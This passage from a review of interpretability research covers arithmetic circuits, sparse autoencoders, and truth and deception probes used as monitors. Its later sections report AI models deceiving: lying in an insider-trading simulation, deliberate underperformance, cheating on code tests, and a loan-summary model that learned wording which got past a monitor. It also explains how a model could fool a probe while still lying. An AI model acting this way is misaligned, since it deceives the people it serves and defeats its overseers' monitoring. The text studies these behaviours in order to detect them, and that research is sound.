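Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test how well a helix fits the number activations in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They started from a prompt with the wrong first number and inserted either the real activation for the right number or the helix fitted to it. The real activation raised the score of the correct answer by up to 8.34 logits, and the helix, which has only nine terms, raised it by up to 7.21. The top nine principal components gave 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial gave 3.09. Removing the helix directions did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. Attention moves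 the helices for the two numbers to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for their sum, and later layers turn it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the method that adds angles in small networks.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to get most arithmetic right. They sorted these neurons by the arithmetic problems that activate them and could assign 91 per cent to a simple rule. One neuron, for instance, is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Many such small effects add up to produce an answer. They call this a "bag of heuristics", which they regard as neither a general algorithm nor a set of memorised answers.

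The disagreement can't come from the choice of models, because both studies included GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B. Part of it disappears because a neuron that reads the helix can implement a heuristic. Let s be the sum. A neuron that is active when cos(360°·(s − 5)/10) is above 0.9 implements the rule "ends in 5", because the cosine is 1 if s ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise. Another neuron that is active when cos(360°·(s − 92)/100) is above 0.95 implements the rule "between 87 and 97, or between 187 and 197". Only 95 and 195 activate both, and the linear part of the helix can distinguish them. The helix describes the format of the numbers, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with it. Ameisen and colleagues interpret the Haiku features similarly, as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method.

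Researchers still dispute how the model gets from the helices for a and b to the helix for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities but could not isolate that step. A helix for the sum is therefore not enough to show that the model uses the Clock algorithm, just as circles in the embeddings were not enough to show this for small networks.

The best evidence for specialised parts comes from knockouts. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, a larger drop than on other sums. A single rotation applied to every sum would not obviously fail so selectively, but the knockouts don't exclude one, because a network could spread the rotation over many neurons, each active for a different range of sums. The researchers also defined the rules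 by eye, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap with the expected sums passed 0.6.

The Haiku features are some evidence that the helix is not a complete account. Some important features respond to sums that start with particular digits, such as 95 or anything in the nineties, and Ameisen and colleagues found that waves like those in the helix can't describe them. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits to individual neurons reproduced about 75 per cent of the performance of the real inputs. The graph also shows more than a "bag" of heuristics, because the heuristics build on one another. Features for digits feed table entries, which feed features for the sum. These findings may depend on how a model splits text into tokens. The models in both studies treat a two-digit number as one token, and a model that splits numbers into digits would need extra steps to combine them.

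### Plausible features from random networks

The Haiku account depends on the features being real parts of the computation, and several results give reason to doubt that they are. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored each feature by having a language model describe it from examples and then use the description to judge which words in other texts activated it. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when each word got a new random vector every time it appeared.

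One explanation is that the text itself is made of sparse features, such as particular words, and even a random network passes them on. The autoencoder would then describe the activations correctly, even though the network does nothing useful with them. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. Features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few.

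Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right features, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Three of four leading types of autoencoder explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type recovered 43 per cent. The researchers also trained autoencoders on real activations with some parts fixed at random values, or with the feature directions kept close to their random starting points. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge through its features. Successful interventions on an autoencoder's features therefore don't show that it has divided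 the activations correctly.

Different dictionaries can also fit the same activations. In the example with two units, the vector (0.5, 0.87) is the sum of the first two features, each with strength 1. A dictionary with (0.5, 0.87) as a feature would reconstruct the vector equally well and with a lower sparsity penalty, because the total strength would be 1 instead of 2. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features can vary between training runs while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that was active on all twelve prompts that the model completed with "during". A larger dictionary divided the concept more finely.

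Feature labels can also be wrong. Working only from text examples, the researchers first labeled a "6 + 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5". They corrected the label by plotting the feature's response to all 10,000 two-digit sums, a complete check that few concepts allow.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) defend the general approach in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. Parts of a transformer pass information to one another largely through linear maps, and the paper proves that any feature read out through such a map must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. The researchers also trained a transformer with a nonlinear final step on modular division. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. The theorem is a good reason to expect linear structure in ordinary transformers, but it assumes that a linear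 readout can recover the feature, and it doesn't establish that a sparse autoencoder will find the right directions.

Another objection applies even to a perfect dictionary. Internal steps such as a counter in a loop may correspond to nothing in the input or output, and the same feature can do different jobs. When Haiku completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, its features for 4 + 5 make the answer 9 more likely but also feed the multiplication, and other features help to determine which effect is stronger. Attribution graphs answer part of this objection by including the connections between features, but they omit how the model determines where to attend. For example, Haiku picks (B), 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the B came from the option marked as correct, but not how the model determined that this option was correct.

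The cross-layer design can also hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a chain of seven links between Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but the model may actually use the longer chain. Across many prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graphs agreed fairly well with the effect of removing it from the model (a rank correlation of 0.72). When the researchers made the same changes in the original model and in the simplified model behind a graph, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

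### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into components instead of building a dictionary of activations. It looks for components that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are needed as rarely as possible to reproduce the network's behaviour. The simplest kind of component reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For instance, the weight matrix [[2, 0], [0, 3]] splits into one component that doubles the first input and another that triples the second. Removing the second component doesn't change the output for the input (4, 0), but it does for (4, 1).

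This difference matters for information that a network carries but doesn't use. In the toy network whose output was 2·h1 + 0·h2, a sparse autoencoder trained on the hidden layer would probably learn a feature for x2. A decomposition of the weights would show that the component copying x2 into h2 is never needed.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied the idea to a language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Goodfire, the company behind the work, counts only about 10,000 subcomponents across the model's 24 weight matrices, and they often become active in contexts with a recognisable meaning or grammatical pattern. The count can't be compared directly with the 30 million features for Haiku, a much more capable model. But the method also divides up attention weights, and attention is where attribution graphs are weakest.

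The division still needs interpretation. Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so the researchers have to group subcomponents into larger parts, and their grouping method misses circuits that span several positions in the text. They also test the subcomponents that the decomposition treats as inactive by searching adversarially for ways to change the output through them, and the decomposition is less robust to this than they would like. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they accept that the supposedly inactive parts are somewhat involved in the computation, so a description using only the active ones is "*mostly* mechanistically faithful".

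## Truth and deception probes in language models

Researchers can trace only part of what a large language model computes, so to find out whether a model is being honest, they often train a probe on statements labelled true or false, or on answers labelled honest or deceptive. These probes often score very well, and since 2019 researchers have been developing tests of what such scores mean.

### Random labels, idle properties and amnesia

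One test, from Hewitt and Liang's (2019) *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. If "cat" is assigned "verb", it is labelled a verb in every sentence. Nothing in a language model corresponds to these labels, so a probe can only memorise them word by word.

A probe with one hidden layer predicted 97.3 per cent of real part-of-speech labels from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and 92.8 per cent of randomly assigned labels. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity. The linear probe's selectivity was 26 points and the other probe's was 4.5, so the linear probe gives much better evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

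A selective probe can still find information that doesn't help a network do its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training pairs was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. Yet probes recovered tense from these networks with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing, and did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses.

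Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the researchers replaced those vectors with random ones, the probes' accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 per cent, but it still didn't depend on whether the task needed tense. In an artificial task, a network even encoded whether a string contained a letter that the researchers had inserted at random. Smaller networks kept less of this information, so spare capacity is probably part of the reason networks encode information they don't need.

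Neither study measured whether a model uses what a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured this for the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*, using the method of that name. They removed the directions a linear probe used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words, compared with its original accuracy of 94 per cent.

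| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% |

BERT's last layer evidently doesn't need the phrase boundaries, though Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may. The test was also easy, because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, accuracy was 58 per cent, and removing information about where phrases end lowered it by about 1.5 points. They found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to BERT, but they compared only six properties.

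### Splitting a truth probe into features

Amnesic probing removes everything a probe reads, so it can't isolate the parts that matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined the parts separately. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, simple factual statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and instructed it to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to each.

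The probe, taken from another group's earlier work, is a single direction w in the model's activations. It separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

To split the probe into parts, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. If its feature directions are d1, d2 and so on, with strengths f1, f2 and so on, the probe's score for an activation vector h is approximately

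w·h ≈ f1·(w·d1) + f2·(w·d2) + …

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features separately by alignment with the probe (the size of w·d) and by influence on the answer (how much a small change in the feature's strength would change the lead of "True" over "False"). Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but most of the features best aligned with the probe are not among those with the most influence on the answer.

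The researchers then ablated sets of features by subtracting their contributions from the activations. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6 per cent, and removing random sets changed 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations hadn't simply broken it. The gap was narrower when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with features from both lists changing 12.2 per cent of answers and probe-only features 8.5 per cent.

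The researchers found that the probe's direction affects the model's answers, although the paper's title suggests that the probe reads something the model doesn't use. Deleting the whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers. Judging a feature by its alignment alone failed because a feature also has to be active. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0 adds nothing to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 10 adds 2. Selecting features by both alignment and strength produced the largest effect of any set of 16.

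| 16 features chosen by | Answers that changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and strength together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High rank on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment alone | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Influence alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chance | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features that contribute most to this probe's score are largely features that the answer also depends on, but the overlap is far from complete. The features chosen by alignment alone moved the probe's score three times as much as the shared ones but changed half as many answers.

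It is much less clear that any of these features are related to lying. In a test on 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the share of correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The features push the answer towards "True", which is honest for some statements and dishonest for others. The model also showed little sign of lying before the ablation. Following the instruction would have made every answer wrong, but 40 per cent were correct, and the model answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements.

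The study covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder. The researchers also tried their method on a probe for cheating in code, where a model writes a program that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder preserved only 26 per cent of that probe's score, so ablating the autoencoder's features barely affected the probe, and the method could not show what the probe was detecting.

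### Reading well and steering well

A truth probe's direction can be used to steer a model, which means pushing its activations along that direction to make the model more truthful. However, the best probe may not give the best direction for steering. Suppose a model has two activations, h1 = T + N and h2 = N, where T is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and N depends on the topic. The best probe computes h1 − h2, which equals T exactly. True and false statements differ on average only in h1, but steering along the probe's direction raises h1 and also lowers h2, which may disturb whatever the model uses the topic for.

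Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹·Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations for the two labels, Σ describes how activations vary within each label, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects for that variation, as the probe h1 − h2 does, and a very large λ gives Δμ. To compare the directions fairly, the researchers set the steering strength for each one so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

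They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models at ten depths, and in 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions were at least as close to Δμ as the best probing directions were. At the layer they studied most closely, the best truth probe shifted the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as Δμ did, while the best sentiment probe shifted them about as much as Δμ.

Steering can also work better on some errors than others. When Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown", the share of "I don't know" answers rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the models had given varying wrong answers, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had kept giving the same wrong answer.

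A direction that a probe can read might come to affect the model's answers as training continues. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this on the Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved at many stages of training. Probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all six model sizes after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Xun then steered each model along the probe's direction at eight stages. Steering changed the answers no more than random directions of the same length in 43 of the 48 cases. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the model away from the right answer. It helped only once, in the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000.

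The directions in Xun's data never reliably became causal, although Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. About two of the 48 cases should cross the significance threshold by chance, so the one that did is weak evidence of a causal effect. A near-perfect probe on a barely trained model may also be picking up something simple in the wording of the prompts, in which case there is no reason to expect the model to use it. Xun also steered only along the probe's own direction, which Sadeghi and Becker found to be a weak choice for truthfulness.

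Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found a different order in two Pythia models. They measured how sensitive the training loss was to a concept's directions, beyond the level given by a control with random labels. For 11 of 12 concepts in one model and 9 of 12 in the other, this sensitivity first peaked before the probe's selectivity rose most steeply. Sensitivity isn't the same as use, as the 5.4 per cent in the table above shows, but the result counts against a general rule that concepts become readable first and start to matter later.

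A probe may find a concept in one part of a model while the model uses it in another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied two models that both interpret and generate images. Probes could read spatial information in the models' image-understanding pathway. Removing directions there did not selectively harm spatial reasoning, but removing one direction associated with image generation did.

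### Deception probes in new situations

A probe that can't steer a model may still be useful for detecting lies if it works on lies unlike those it was trained on. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and others trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in situations where models deceive without being told to, such as a simulated insider-trading case. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on each kind of deception, tested them on the other kind, and found that how well a probe detects deception can differ from how well it controls it.

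*Rift* (2026) reports the most optimistic results. A probe trained only on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and a detector built on Qwen models also worked on two other model families. However, the models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the researchers had instructed them to lie. Such a probe might be detecting their response to the instruction, which would be absent when a model deceives on its own.

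*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared probes trained for 16 kinds of deception, mainly in Gemma 2 9B, and found limited uniformity among the kinds. The probe trained for a given kind was among the three best at detecting it for only eight of the 16. Many of the probes easily detected some kinds, such as hoaxes and forgery, which suggests a partly shared signal. The paper leaves open whether the probes would work on models that plan over many steps and use tools, where deception could do more damage.

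The test data may also be easier to classify than the responses a monitor would see in real use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), researchers took probes trained on role-played deception and tested them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Another language model labelled each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and the researchers discarded the ambiguous ones, which a monitor would also have to score.

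*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody yet has the examples needed to check a detector for strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has fooled its owner, but it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The researchers suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting out of habit rather than trying to deceive.

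In language models, the label "deceptive" can cover both planned behaviour and learned reflexes. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another model, which made the decision. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this or learned it as a reflex.

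Prompts that induce deception are also ambiguous. A model that plays a deceptive character may only be following an instruction to write fiction. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so an answer that contradicts its earlier ones may be honest. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might generalise to strategic ones, but testing this would again require strategic examples that researchers can label with confidence.

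### Probes as monitors

Labels are easier to get for detecting harmful requests, and companies already use probes for this. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that Google DeepMind has deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to help stop people from using it for cyberattacks. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to check every request.

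The probes were less reliable when the input changed, particularly when it got longer. If a probe averages its scores over a text, ten suspicious words that score 5 each among 9,990 words that score 0 give an average of only 0.005. Taking the highest score instead gives 5, and a design based on this idea handled long texts better. The best results came from using the probe for clear cases and a language model for the other 8 per cent or so. The improved probes still did little to stop attackers who keep adapting their prompts.

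Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar approach, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that was nearly as robust as separate classifier models on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe's mistakes also overlapped less with the classifiers' mistakes than the classifiers' mistakes did with each other, which makes the probe useful as a first check.

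A probe can be useful even if the model does not use the information the probe reads. Google's probe is useful if its score rises when someone asks for help with an attack, whether or not Gemini's answer depends on that information. But a correlation found in training may not hold elsewhere. Suppose a model's lies depend on one feature, and a second feature happens to accompany it in every training example. A probe that reads the second feature will score perfectly on similar test examples but miss every lie that lacks that feature. Tiwari and colleagues cite a study in which accurate probes were detecting the format of the task.

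Further training can also break the link, since the model can lose the second feature without any change in its behaviour. The risk is greater if developers penalise the model whenever the probe flags a lie, because the model can then avoid the penalty by changing what the probe reads while continuing to lie.

A probe that reads a feature the model uses is less vulnerable to accidental changes, but it isn't necessarily a better lie detector. The shared features in Gemma affected the answers, but a monitor built on them would mostly have measured a push towards "True". A model might also lie without using the feature. Causal tests are therefore useful, but they can't replace testing a probe on varied and unfamiliar examples.

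### From a probe's score to a claim about honesty

Suppose a deception probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then 100,000 answers include 100 deceptive ones. The probe flags 95 of these along with 999 honest ones, so a flagged answer has only about a 9 per cent chance of being deceptive. A flag therefore justifies a closer look, but not the conclusion that the model lied.

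An answer that the probe doesn't flag seems much safer, because only 5 of the remaining 98,906 are deceptive. But this assumes that the probe catches 95 per cent of the kind of deception in question. If it catches only 20 per cent of strategic lies, its scores won't show that it is missing the rest. Nobody has measured that rate, for the reasons Smith and colleagues give. So the absence of a flag is good evidence of honesty only in situations like those in which researchers have tested the probe.

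Ravichander and colleagues think that failing to train a working probe can be more informative than succeeding, because a network can't use information it doesn't contain. But a linear probe can fail because the information is in a nonlinear form, as Saurez and colleagues found with modular division. A linear probe's failure therefore shows only that the information isn't available in linear form at that layer.

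If a deception probe passes a control task and works on new kinds of examples, the model's activations differ consistently between honest and deceptive cases. If removing the probe's direction from the activations also changes the model's answers, the model uses at least part of the information the probe detects. Neither result shows what the model is trying to achieve, because an automatic response and a plan could produce the same probe score.

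Smith and colleagues recommend investigating a model's aims by changing what it believes about its situation and checking how its behaviour changes. In the loan case, researchers could tell the model that nothing is monitoring the summaries. If it starts to mention nationality openly, its earlier wording probably depended on what it believed about the monitor. If its wording stays the same, habit is the more likely explanation.
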